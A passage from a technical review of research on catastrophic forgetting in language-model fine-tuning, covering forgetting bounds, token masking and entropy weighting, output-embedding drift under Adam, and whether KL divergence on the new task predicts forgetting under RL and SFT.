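Here Δ is the total change in the weights, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight changes in each direction. Human-written text can have a non-zero average gradient, so its loss can rise or fall from the first step.

### When a first-order model can bound forgetting

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of such an approximation. They started with models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that gave correct answers for a set of facts, fine-tuned them on other facts with LoRA, and tracked 64 protected facts in each condition. A fact's margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one. A fact counts as forgotten when its margin falls below zero.

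Su and Zhang built the first-order model by nudging the weights in eight directions, repeating the same training steps and recording how each margin changed. Its predictions for new nudges had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest they had validated the approximation on.

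They then bounded the probability of forgetting instead of predicting it. The random order of the training examples pushes a margin up and down, and Freedman's inequality limits how far such pushes are likely to add up:

P(forgetting) ≤ exp( −(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)) ).

The distance a is the smallest gap between the margin and a boundary just above zero in a reference run. V is the variance of the accumulated pushes, c is the largest single push, and R is how much the margin's responses to a nudge change during training. In an invented example with a = 1 and V = c = 0.05, the bound is 0.6% if R is 0.2 and 24% if R is 0.6. If R is at least a, there is no bound.

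Across 112 conditions, a simplified bound that ignores *R* certified 81% of the facts as having less than a 5% chance of being forgotten. It was too optimistic in 14 conditions, always on facts where *R* was at least *a*. The complete bound certified only 24% of the facts, and the models forgot none of those in 34,256 checks. The complete bound is very conservative, since the models also retained most facts with a large *R*.

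The mathematical guarantee covers only the linear approximation. Success on real models is an empirical result, shown only for 40 or 80 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the gradient of each small batch directly. With Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the responses stopped being linear after about ten steps.

### A bound from the training loss alone

Calculating the overlap requires old text. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, derive a bound on the rise in old loss from a single step that uses only the loss L on the current batch of new data:

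rise ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L.

C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof has three steps:

1. Expand the change in old loss into the overlap term and a curvature term.
2. Replace the overlap with the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is never smaller. The length of the old gradient stays below a constant if the inputs and weights are bounded.
3. Bound the length of the new gradient. With respect to the logits, this gradient is p − q, where p is the model's distribution and q puts all its weight on the correct token. Pinsker's inequality limits the length of p − q to √(2L), and the rest of the network adds at most a constant factor.

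The bound is loose in two ways. Step 2 discards the direction of the update, so an update that improves the model's predictions on the old text gets the same bound as one that worsens them. Step 3 overestimates the effect of the hardest tokens, because the length of p − q never exceeds 1.41, while √(2L) is 5.3 for a token with a probability of one in a million.

Still, the leading term suggests a simple rule, which Prashant and colleagues call FINCH. It sets the learning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a cap. If the loss falls from 4 nats to 0.25, the learning rate quadruples. Standard schedules instead lower the learning rate over most of training, after a short warm-up.

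### Training tokens the base model finds unlikely

A more specific claim is that most of the forgetting comes from individual training tokens that the base model gives a low probability. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models forget less when they train on their own solutions. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct's average perplexity was 4.83 on the human-written solutions and 1.16 on its own correct solutions.

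To test whether unlikely tokens explain the difference, they kept the human solutions but left every token with a perplexity above 2.5 out of the loss. These are the tokens to which the model gives a probability below 0.4, about 20–24% of the total. For Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned on MBPP with LoRA, the results were:

| Tokens left out of the loss | Share of tokens (%) | Average change on other tasks (%) | Change on MBPP (%) |
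|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −38.2 | −25.2 |
| Random tokens | 25 | −8.6 | −15.6 |
| Lowest perplexity | 25 | −7.9 | −18.7 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 6.3 | −2.9 | −11.4 |
| Perplexity above 2.5 | 23.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

Masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below one in 1,000 prevented most of the damage, which supports the claim. But masking a random quarter of all tokens also prevented more than three quarters of the damage, even though it left most of the unlikely tokens unmasked. The run without masking was clearly poor, since it made the model worse even at MBPP.

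The learning rate caused at least part of the forgetting. For Llama 3 8B, lowering it from 0.00002 to 0.0000001 reduced the drop on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6% without any masking. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the loss of general capabilities while the model learns the target domain about as well.

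Masking also reduced the length of the change in Llama's weights from 17.75 to 0.55. Wu and colleagues therefore compared masking with runs in which dropout and weight decay, two standard forms of regularization, kept the change almost as small. Those runs still lost 3.5–11.2% on other tasks, so smaller weight changes do not explain all of masking's benefit.

### Unsure or confidently contradicted

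A low probability on a training token can mean the model is unsure, or that it is confident in a different token. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the second case a confident conflict and blame it for most forgetting. In a pilot experiment, they masked tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is. This nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

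Their full method multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20, the maximum possible entropy. The table shows this weight and Wu and colleagues' mask for three invented predictions over 20 tokens, with any remaining probability spread evenly.

| Prediction | Probability of correct token | Length of p − q | Weight with masking | Weight with entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
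| Unsure among 20 tokens | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 97% confident in a wrong token | 0.01 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 97% confident in the correct token | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.07 |

Entropy weighting keeps tokens that the model predicts with low confidence, whereas masking discards them. It also reduces the weight of tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly, but those tokens have almost no gradient anyway.

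Diao and colleagues attribute the harm to the very large gradients of confident conflicts, which are tokens where the model confidently predicts something else. At the logits, however, the gradient for a confident conflict is only about 40% larger than for a token the model is unsure about. Another possible reason is that reversing a confident prediction takes many updates in the same direction.

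They fine-tuned three models on 19,000 mathematics problems with solutions from a larger model:

| Model | Mathematics: before, SFT, entropy-weighted (%) | General tests: before, SFT, entropy-weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3, 69.4, 69.3 | 81.1, 76.5, 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8, 66.5, 65.5 | 84.8, 81.6, 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5, 40.1, 39.4 | 76.6, 70.6, 72.7 |

Qwen2.5-32B is the best evidence, because it learned a lot under both methods and forgot about a third as much with entropy weighting. Qwen3-4B learned almost nothing from either method, so its result is weak evidence about whether the weighting slows learning. In GLM4-9B, about two thirds of the forgetting remained, which suggests that confident conflicts are not the only cause.

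The weighting also hinders some changes a developer may want. Correcting an outdated fact is by definition a confident conflict, and Diao and colleagues advise against using the method for that purpose.

### Rewriting the training targets

*MixSD* changes the training text rather than the loss. The base model writes a new answer, sampling each token either with the correct answer in its prompt or, with probability λ, without it. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers then teaches the fact mostly in words the model would have used anyway.

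In one experiment, the models learned facts about invented people, places and organisations. Each cell gives the share of facts recalled, followed by the average score on five general benchmarks, both in percent.

| Model | Before | Original answers | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0, 56.5 | 99, 14.3 | 96, 8.6 | 100, 39.9 | 97, 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0, 82.6 | 100, 43.2 | 99, 76.4 | 94, 74.3 | 89, 77.5 |
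| Qwen3-8B | 0, 72.2 | 100, 46.1 | 100, 66.7 | 99, 70.0 | 97, 72.4 |

On the fact datasets, 27–42% of the original target tokens had an NLL above 8 nats under the base model, compared with 4–8% of the tokens in the new targets made with λ = 0.3. But 81–98% of the distinct original tokens above that threshold still appeared somewhere in the new targets, so the method removed many unlikely tokens while keeping most of the new names.

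The smallest model's result is harder to explain, because with λ = 0 its targets were also more probable than the original answers, yet it forgot more. Rewriting changes the wording and format of the answers as well as their probability, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unlikely tokens.

*MixSD* also tested whether the direction of the weight change matters more than its size. It used the Fisher matrix to measure the average curvature along the direction of the update, relative to a random direction. Across about 40 checkpoints per model size, this ratio correlated with forgetting at 0.56 to 0.82, compared with 0.02 to 0.34 for the squared size of the change. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the ratio, because *MixSD* estimated the Fisher matrix from the same five benchmarks it used to measure forgetting.

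### The objection that hard tokens carry the new knowledge

A model gives a low probability to a name it has never seen, so a method that ignores unlikely tokens may prevent learning as well as forgetting. Prashant and colleagues tested this with 200 invented author biographies. They compared FINCH with several methods, including the one in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), which gives more weight to whole training examples on which the pretrained model already has a low loss. Each table cell gives accuracy on the new facts in percent, then the average change on four general benchmarks in percentage points.

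| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5, 0 | 52.8, 0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5, −9.6 | 83.3, −9.0 |
| SFT with a lower learning rate | 65.8, −1.5 | 69.5, −1.4 |
| Masking unlikely tokens | 53.8, +0.6 | 50.8, −3.4 |
| More weight on easy examples | 77.5, −8.0 | 76.0, −12.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3, +0.1 | 84.3, −1.2 |

Masking prevented the models from learning the biographies, so the objection is right for this kind of data. It matters less for Python or mathematics, where the model may already have most of the skill and the unlikely tokens may mostly reflect style.

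FINCH keeps every token in the loss and takes smaller steps while the loss is high. Across two models and three tasks, it reduced the summed drop in general scores from 61.9 points to 3.9. Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on the biographies still lost 2.6 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 13.9 under ordinary fine-tuning.

These results are good evidence that the schedule works but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. The bound assumes SGD, while the experiments used AdamW. The benefit could also come just from starting slowly. Testing a schedule that rises at the same pace regardless of the loss would help distinguish these explanations.

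### How absent tokens drift

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting on tokens that never appear in the new data. Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the network's final state into logits. Each token t has its own vector w_t, and its logit is z_t = w_t · h, where the context vector h is that final state, the network's summary of the text so far.

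When the correct token is y, the loss is

L = −z_y + ln Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The derivative of the second term with respect to z_t is p_t, the token's softmax probability. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. Because z_t = w_t · h, multiplying by h gives the gradient for each vector:

- (p_t − 1) h for the correct token
- p_t h for every other token.

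Each gradient descent step pulls the correct token's vector towards the context and pushes all the other tokens' vectors away. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.97, the pushes on the other tokens have a total weight of 0.03. If it gave the correct token 0.01, they have a total weight of 0.99. Training tokens to which the model gave low probability therefore push hardest on the rest of the vocabulary.

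Training only ever pushes down the probability of a token that never occurs as a target in the new data. In a model training on Korean, an English word might have a probability of one in a million at each position, so with SGD each push would be negligible.

Adam removes most of this difference in scale. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Ignoring weight decay, it then moves the weight by

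−η m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is the same at every step, m and √v have the same size and nearly cancel:

| Constant gradient | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ (fraction of η) | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ (fraction of η) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 | 0.001 |

At Adam's usual ε, a gradient of 10⁻⁷ produces nearly the same step as one 100,000 times larger. The size of the step depends mostly on whether the gradient keeps the same sign. Gradients that alternate in sign cancel in m, but those of a token absent from the new data keep pointing in much the same direction, because the contexts in that data have a lot in common.

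Prashant and colleagues' results on gradient clipping fit this account. Reducing the gradient's maximum length from 1 to 0.01 hardly changed what Qwen3-4B learned or forgot. Accuracy on the new facts dropped sharply only at 0.001 and 0.0001. If the gradient is spread evenly over four billion weights, a length of 0.01 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per weight, well above the usual ε, and a length of 0.0001 is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, well below it.

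### Freezing weights and raising epsilon

To find out which changes cause forgetting, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at a time and trained the rest on Korean. The main group was output-embedding weights with very small gradients (√v below 10⁻⁶). As a control, they froze the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the input and output embeddings. In separate runs, they froze no weights and instead raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer.

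| Model | Forgetting (nats) | Removed by freezing output weights (%) | Removed by freezing body weights (%) | Removed by larger ε (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 31.4 | 11.2 | 43.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 33.7 | 0.4 | 44.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 37.0 | 2.9 | 48.1 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 31.3 | 4.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 51.0 | 12.3 | 67.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | not tested | not tested | 60.2 |
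| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | not tested | not tested | 65.3 |

Neither method reduced average learning in these runs. Freezing input embeddings with similarly small gradients had almost no effect. The explanation predicts this, because an input embedding gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text.

Two other methods target absent tokens directly. One freezes the vectors of tokens that occur fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, and the other updates a vector only when its token appears in the current batch. In the five models used in the freezing test, both methods reduced forgetting about as much as the larger ε did, so the larger ε probably helps by keeping the vectors of rare tokens from drifting, rather than through some other effect.

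Output embeddings explain only part of the forgetting, since freezing them left between 49% and 69% of it. Freezing weights with larger gradients in the body of the network often reduced forgetting too, but it also impaired learning.

Reversing the drift after training doesn't repair the forgetting either. The vectors of absent tokens moved largely in one shared direction, but removing that movement recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing the rest of their movement instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. Han and colleagues infer that the model learns to compensate for the drift during training, so undoing only the drift leaves the model correcting for a shift that is no longer there.

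### Vocabulary deficiency

Han and colleagues also propose a measure, vocabulary deficiency, for ranking the risk of forgetting before training. It is the share of positions in the old test text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, so calculating it requires only counting tokens.

| New data | Vocabulary deficiency (%) | Forgetting, Pythia-410M (nats) | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B (nats) |
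|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9 | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Code | 55.9 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Korean | 63.2 | 0.657 | 0.512 |

The order is the same in both models and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The size of the gap is misleading because Han and colleagues trained on Korean at a learning rate of 0.0001 and on mathematics and code at 0.00003. When they trained Pythia-410M on code at the higher rate, forgetting rose to 0.325 nats. Korean caused about twice as much forgetting as code at equal learning rates, compared with eight times as much at the original rates.

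Three kinds of data are also too few to establish a general relationship. Across ten combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 that Han and colleagues had set in advance.

### Where the explanation stops working

Results for Pythia-410M varied widely between random seeds. Across six runs on Korean, the larger ε removed between 4.6% and 46.6% of the forgetting, with a mean of 31.0%. The change in learning ranged from a loss of 32.9% to a gain of 16.8%, so in some runs the method protected the old text poorly and also reduced learning. Pythia-160M collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, with a rise of 3.1 nats, and the larger ε made the forgetting 22% worse. At lower learning rates, the larger ε removed more than 70% of the forgetting.

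Most of the experiments used Korean training data, which shares little vocabulary with the English and code in the test set. The larger ε on the output layer removed only 5.6–14.6% of the forgetting when the new data was Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, but 29.8–43.3% when it was a Korean version of Alpaca. On the English version, freezing the feed-forward layers in the body removed 27.9–44.8% of the forgetting but reduced learning by 3.7–15.4%. Much ordinary fine-tuning probably resembles the English case, where the vocabulary is familiar and most of the forgetting happens outside the output layer.

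Han and colleagues report mean losses, so it is only an inference that absent tokens cause the heavy tail in per-token losses. These tokens are common in the old text. After training on Korean, they account for 63% of test positions. If all of Pythia-410M's forgetting fell on them, their loss would rise by about 1 nat on average, which would be a broad increase rather than a few extreme losses.

The same drift can affect some positions much more than others. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the logits of all tokens absent from the new data by 2. The NLL of each absent token rises by only 0.06 nats at a position where those tokens together had 99% of the probability, because normalization cancels most of the drop, but by 1.99 nats where they had 1%. The rise can't exceed 2 nats at any position, so a rise of 10 nats would require a much larger shift in some logits. Grouping the change in per-token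 NLL by how often each token occurs in the new data would show whether such shifts happen.

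## Whether drift on the new task predicts forgetting

Measuring forgetting usually takes old text, which a developer may not have. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose a predictor that needs only the new task: the forward KL from the base model to the fine-tuned model on the new task's inputs. They use it to explain why RL often forgets less than SFT. Their argument runs as follows:

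1. At equal accuracy on the new task, RL forgets less than SFT.
2. Forward KL on new-task inputs predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it.
3. Among the many models that solve a new task, RL tends to find one with a low KL from the base model, because it trains on the model's own answers.
4. RL therefore forgets less because it keeps KL low.

Mathematically, new-task KL need not predict forgetting. A model could answer every new-task question exactly as before and fail at everything else, or change completely on the new task and nowhere else. Any link must come from how networks share weights between tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism.

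### RL and SFT at equal accuracy

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. RL gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. SFT used the same questions, with worked answers from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval (following instructions) and HumanEval (coding).

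A single learning rate could favour either method, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between new-task accuracy and performance on old benchmarks. RL raised new-task accuracy with almost no change on the old benchmarks. SFT lowered scores on those benchmarks, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a large drop. On chemistry, SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off.

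*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With RL, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60.4 points on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and its average score on other tasks did not fall. With SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, it gained 25.5 points on Countdown and lost an average of 36.4 points on the other tasks.

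In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained a vision-language model on seven tasks in a row. SFT cut its score on MMMU, a university-level test with images, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while RL raised it to 54.2%. However, the SFT learning rate was ten times the RL learning rate, which could explain part of the difference.

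In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found substantial forgetting under RL as well, using five newer visual reasoning tasks. They argue that earlier comparisons used datasets old enough for the models to have seen similar material in pretraining.

How much a model forgets during SFT also depends on which model wrote the training answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on solutions from Qwen3-32B, and Gemma forgot much more broadly. The Qwen student even beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A teacher from the same family probably writes answers to which the student already assigns high probability, which fits the KL argument. But the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned and the Qwen model was not, so Gemma may have forgotten more because it started with more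 abilities to lose.

### Prediction within one setup

Testing the KL predictor requires many complete training runs, which take a lot of compute for language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, every even digit is correct. As in many language tasks, very different output distributions can all be fully accurate.

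The network was pretrained on 500 digit images and 500 clothing images from FashionMNIST, then fine-tuned on digits alone. Forgetting was measured as the drop in accuracy on the clothing images. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any answer with the same parity as the digit in the image.

Each method produced about 500 results, including checkpoints from the middle of training. When plotted against forward KL, forgetting followed nearly the same curve for every method. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variance in forgetting, an R² of 0.96. Other predictors did worse:

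| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared-error distance between outputs on the new task | 0.56 |
| Size of the weight change, three versions | 0.34–0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, two versions | 0.52–0.55 |

Reverse KL clearly comes close to forward KL as a predictor of forgetting, although Shenfeld and colleagues write that no alternative does. The toy task therefore gives little reason to prefer one direction. The comparison also leaves out the most direct alternative, KL on the clothing images, which is easy to measure here even though its equivalent is hard to measure for a language model with an unknown training history.

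Part of the correlation could come from training time, because KL and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues. Including mid-training checkpoints adds to this effect. Training time can't be the whole explanation, because the size of the weight change also tends to grow with training but predicted forgetting much less well.

They also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. In their runs, the weight updates appeared sparse because bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, rounds very small updates away. Training in 32-bit precision gave the same performance with no sparsity.

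For the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the fit alone whether the scatter comes from noise or from a cause that isn't reflected in KL.

### Prediction across models and tasks

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with two small models and three new tasks, estimating forward KL from 100 examples of each task. They compared RL with SFT on the base model's own correct answers and with SFT on correct answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each cell gives the average drop on other tasks in percentage points, then the KL.

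| Model and new task | SFT on its own answers | SFT on the larger model's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9, 52.4 | 26.2, 61.1 | 1.6, 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6, 39.3 | 28.9, 48.4 | 0.3, 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3, 796.7 | 24.2, 1254.7 | −0.6, 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0, 25.0 | 6.2, 47.8 | 0.6, 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0, 3.0 | 11.9, 9.2 | 0.5, 0.4 |
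| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5, 896.1 | 29.5, 846.6 | 0.9, 34.9 |

RL has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. The correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52 across all 18 runs and 0.37 without the RL runs. Much of the correlation therefore comes from the difference between RL and SFT, and KL poorly predicts which SFT run will forget more.

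The relationship between KL and forgetting also varies between tasks. Qwen2.5 lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 after SFT on MMLU, but only 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9 after RL on Countdown. If these KL values are summed over whole answers, longer answers could explain some of the difference. Either way, a developer can't use a curve measured on one task to predict forgetting on another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* tested the predictor on documents instead of question-answering tasks. The new data was either biomedical text or invented news that contradicts the models' existing knowledge. The table gives the correlation between KL on the new data and the drop on two benchmarks.

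| Model and new data | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, news | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none is. The negative correlations therefore don't show that more drift causes less forgetting.

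These results are still hard to reconcile with a strong general law. The approximate 95% interval for the correlation of −0.55 runs from −0.94 to 0.47, which excludes the correlation of 0.84 that an R² of 0.71 would imply if the relationship were a straight line. However, training on biomedical text generally caused less forgetting than training on the news, so there was less variation to predict.

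The same experiments suggest that how much a skill improved in post-training also predicts forgetting. Instruction following, mathematics and coding gained the most from post-training and lost the most in later fine-tuning. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later drop was 0.83 to 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth.

These correlations are somewhat inflated because the score before fine-tuning is used to calculate both the gain and the drop, so a lucky score makes both look larger. But luck can't explain a 25-point drop in mathematics. A comparison with the model as it was before post-training might show which skills are at risk, which a single KL value for the new task cannot do.

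Some researchers now use new-task KL as a proxy for forgetting. For example, *GFT* (2026), which proposes a method between SFT and RL, reports KL on the training data alongside benchmark scores. The evidence supports using this proxy to compare RL with SFT on the same task, but not to choose between two similar methods or to compare different tasks.

### Why training on its own answers keeps a model close

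RL differs from SFT both in using the model's own answers and in learning from wrong ones. To separate these, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on chemistry with four methods:

| Method | Whose answers | Learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, the RL method in their main experiments | The model's own | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own | No |
| SimPO | External | Yes |
| SFT | External | No |

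GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with much lower KL, and they forgot less. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. The experiment covers only one model and one task, but it is good evidence that KL and forgetting depend mainly on whether the model trains on its own answers.

The theory behind this starts with filtering. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability s. Sampling answers from it and discarding the wrong ones gives a new distribution, in which each correct answer has probability p0(y)/s. For any distribution q that is always correct,

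KL(q || p0) = KL(q || filtered distribution) − ln s.

The first term on the right is zero only when q is the filtered distribution. Filtering therefore gives the always-correct distribution closest to the base model in reverse KL, with a divergence of −ln s. For a base model that is right 20% of the time, always being right requires a reverse KL of at least 1.61 nats. For one that is right 1% of the time, it requires at least 4.61 nats.

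The next table uses an invented question with two correct answers, A and B. The base model prefers A to B but usually gives a wrong answer.

| Model | A | B | Wrong answers | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.61 | infinite |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.90 | infinite |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 | infinite |

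All three fine-tuned models are perfectly accurate. SFT on a teacher's answers can produce any of them, depending on which answer the teacher writes.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct model closest to the starting model, among those the network can represent. They treat each RL step as two projections, first filtering the current model's answers and then fitting the model to those that remain.

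### A gap between the theorem and the predictor

The theorem is about reverse KL, while the predictor is forward KL. As the table shows, forward KL is infinite for any model that never gives a wrong answer the base model sometimes gave. This also affects Shenfeld and colleagues' "oracle" experiment in the toy task, which trains the network on labels from the supposedly closest correct distribution, defined as the one with the lowest forward KL among those that are always correct. Taken literally, this definition makes all of those distributions infinitely far away if the base model gives wrong digits any probability. The abstract of their ICLR 2026 version keeps both claims and doesn't name a KL direction for either.

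Allowing a small error rate closes most of the gap. Among distributions with the same error rate, the one that keeps the base model's relative probabilities within the correct answers and within the wrong answers has the lowest KL in both directions. As the error rate approaches zero, this distribution approaches the filtered distribution. The theorem and the predictor therefore imply the same best target, and the oracle experiment still makes sense if its labels came from that distribution.

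The size of the forward KL is harder to interpret. For a base model that is right 20% of the time, the lowest possible values are:

| Remaining error rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 1% | 1.54 | 3.19 |
| 0.01% | 1.61 | 6.87 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy improves by less than one percentage point, but forward KL more than doubles. Forward KL on the new task therefore partly measures how thoroughly a model has stopped making its old mistakes, which is not damage.

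The theorem also describes an idealised form of training. It assumes that the set of possible models has a particular mathematical structure, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge neural networks generally lack. It assumes too that each update fits the filtered answers exactly or nearly so, whereas real training takes small gradient steps.

Those steps can lead somewhere else. Take the simplest possible model, with one adjustable logit for each answer. A small step of ordinary policy gradient, the basic RL update, changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

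p(y) (R(y) − J),

where R(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and J is the current success rate. In the example with answers A and B, the logit of A at first rises three times as fast as that of B, because A is three times as likely. The gap keeps growing, and in the long run the model always answers A. Its reverse KL is then 1.90 nats, not the minimum of 1.61. That is still much closer than the 3.00 nats of a model that always answers B, so RL does favour answers near the base model, but it need not find the nearest solution.

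### Why filtered answers are not enough for SFT

SFT can cause substantial forgetting even when it trains on the base model's own correct answers. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per question from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. After training on MMLU, the small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after RL. Because the SFT answers came from the filtered distribution, this suggests that forgetting depends on more than the distribution of the training answers.

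Its KL was also high, at 39.3 against 4.1 for RL, so the model ended far from the distribution that produced its training data. This is consistent with the link between KL and forgetting, but it shows that training on answers close to the base model's does not guarantee that the fine-tuned model stays close to the base model. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in their tests, but the model then did not reach the same accuracy on the new task.

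When the model generated new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT on them reached accuracy similar to or higher than ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. This makes sense because training on a fixed set of answers keeps moving the model towards their particular wording. Once the model is always correct, training on fresh samples doesn't change it on average, since they come from its own distribution.

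The document experiments give a similar result. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* trained each model on new documents that the model had first rephrased. For Qwen2.5 7B, instruction following fell from 80.7% to 63.9% with rephrased news and to 65.8% with the original text, so rephrasing did not help.

### Whether low KL causes less forgetting

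The oracle experiment is the best causal evidence because it manipulates the target distribution. In the toy task, SFT on labels from the closest correct distribution forgot less than RL at the same accuracy. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. So low forgetting does not require RL, at least in the toy task.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in language models: SFT on answers collected during an RL run forgot only slightly more than RL did.

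These experiments do not isolate the effect of KL, however. Labels to which the base model already assigns high probability also produce smaller gradients, and probably smaller changes on old inputs. New-task KL could be a good indicator of a small update without being the reason the model retains old skills.

A more direct test is to penalise KL on the new task and see whether forgetting falls. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) did this while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. They also tried versions of the methods that mask unlikely tokens or weight tokens by entropy, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance for other data, in this case general instruction examples.

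| Method | Translation quality (COMET score) | General benchmarks (%) | Following instructions about the translation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary SFT | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| KL penalty on translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| Masking unlikely tokens | 86.5 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| Weighting by entropy | 87.0 | 57.8 | 31.9 |
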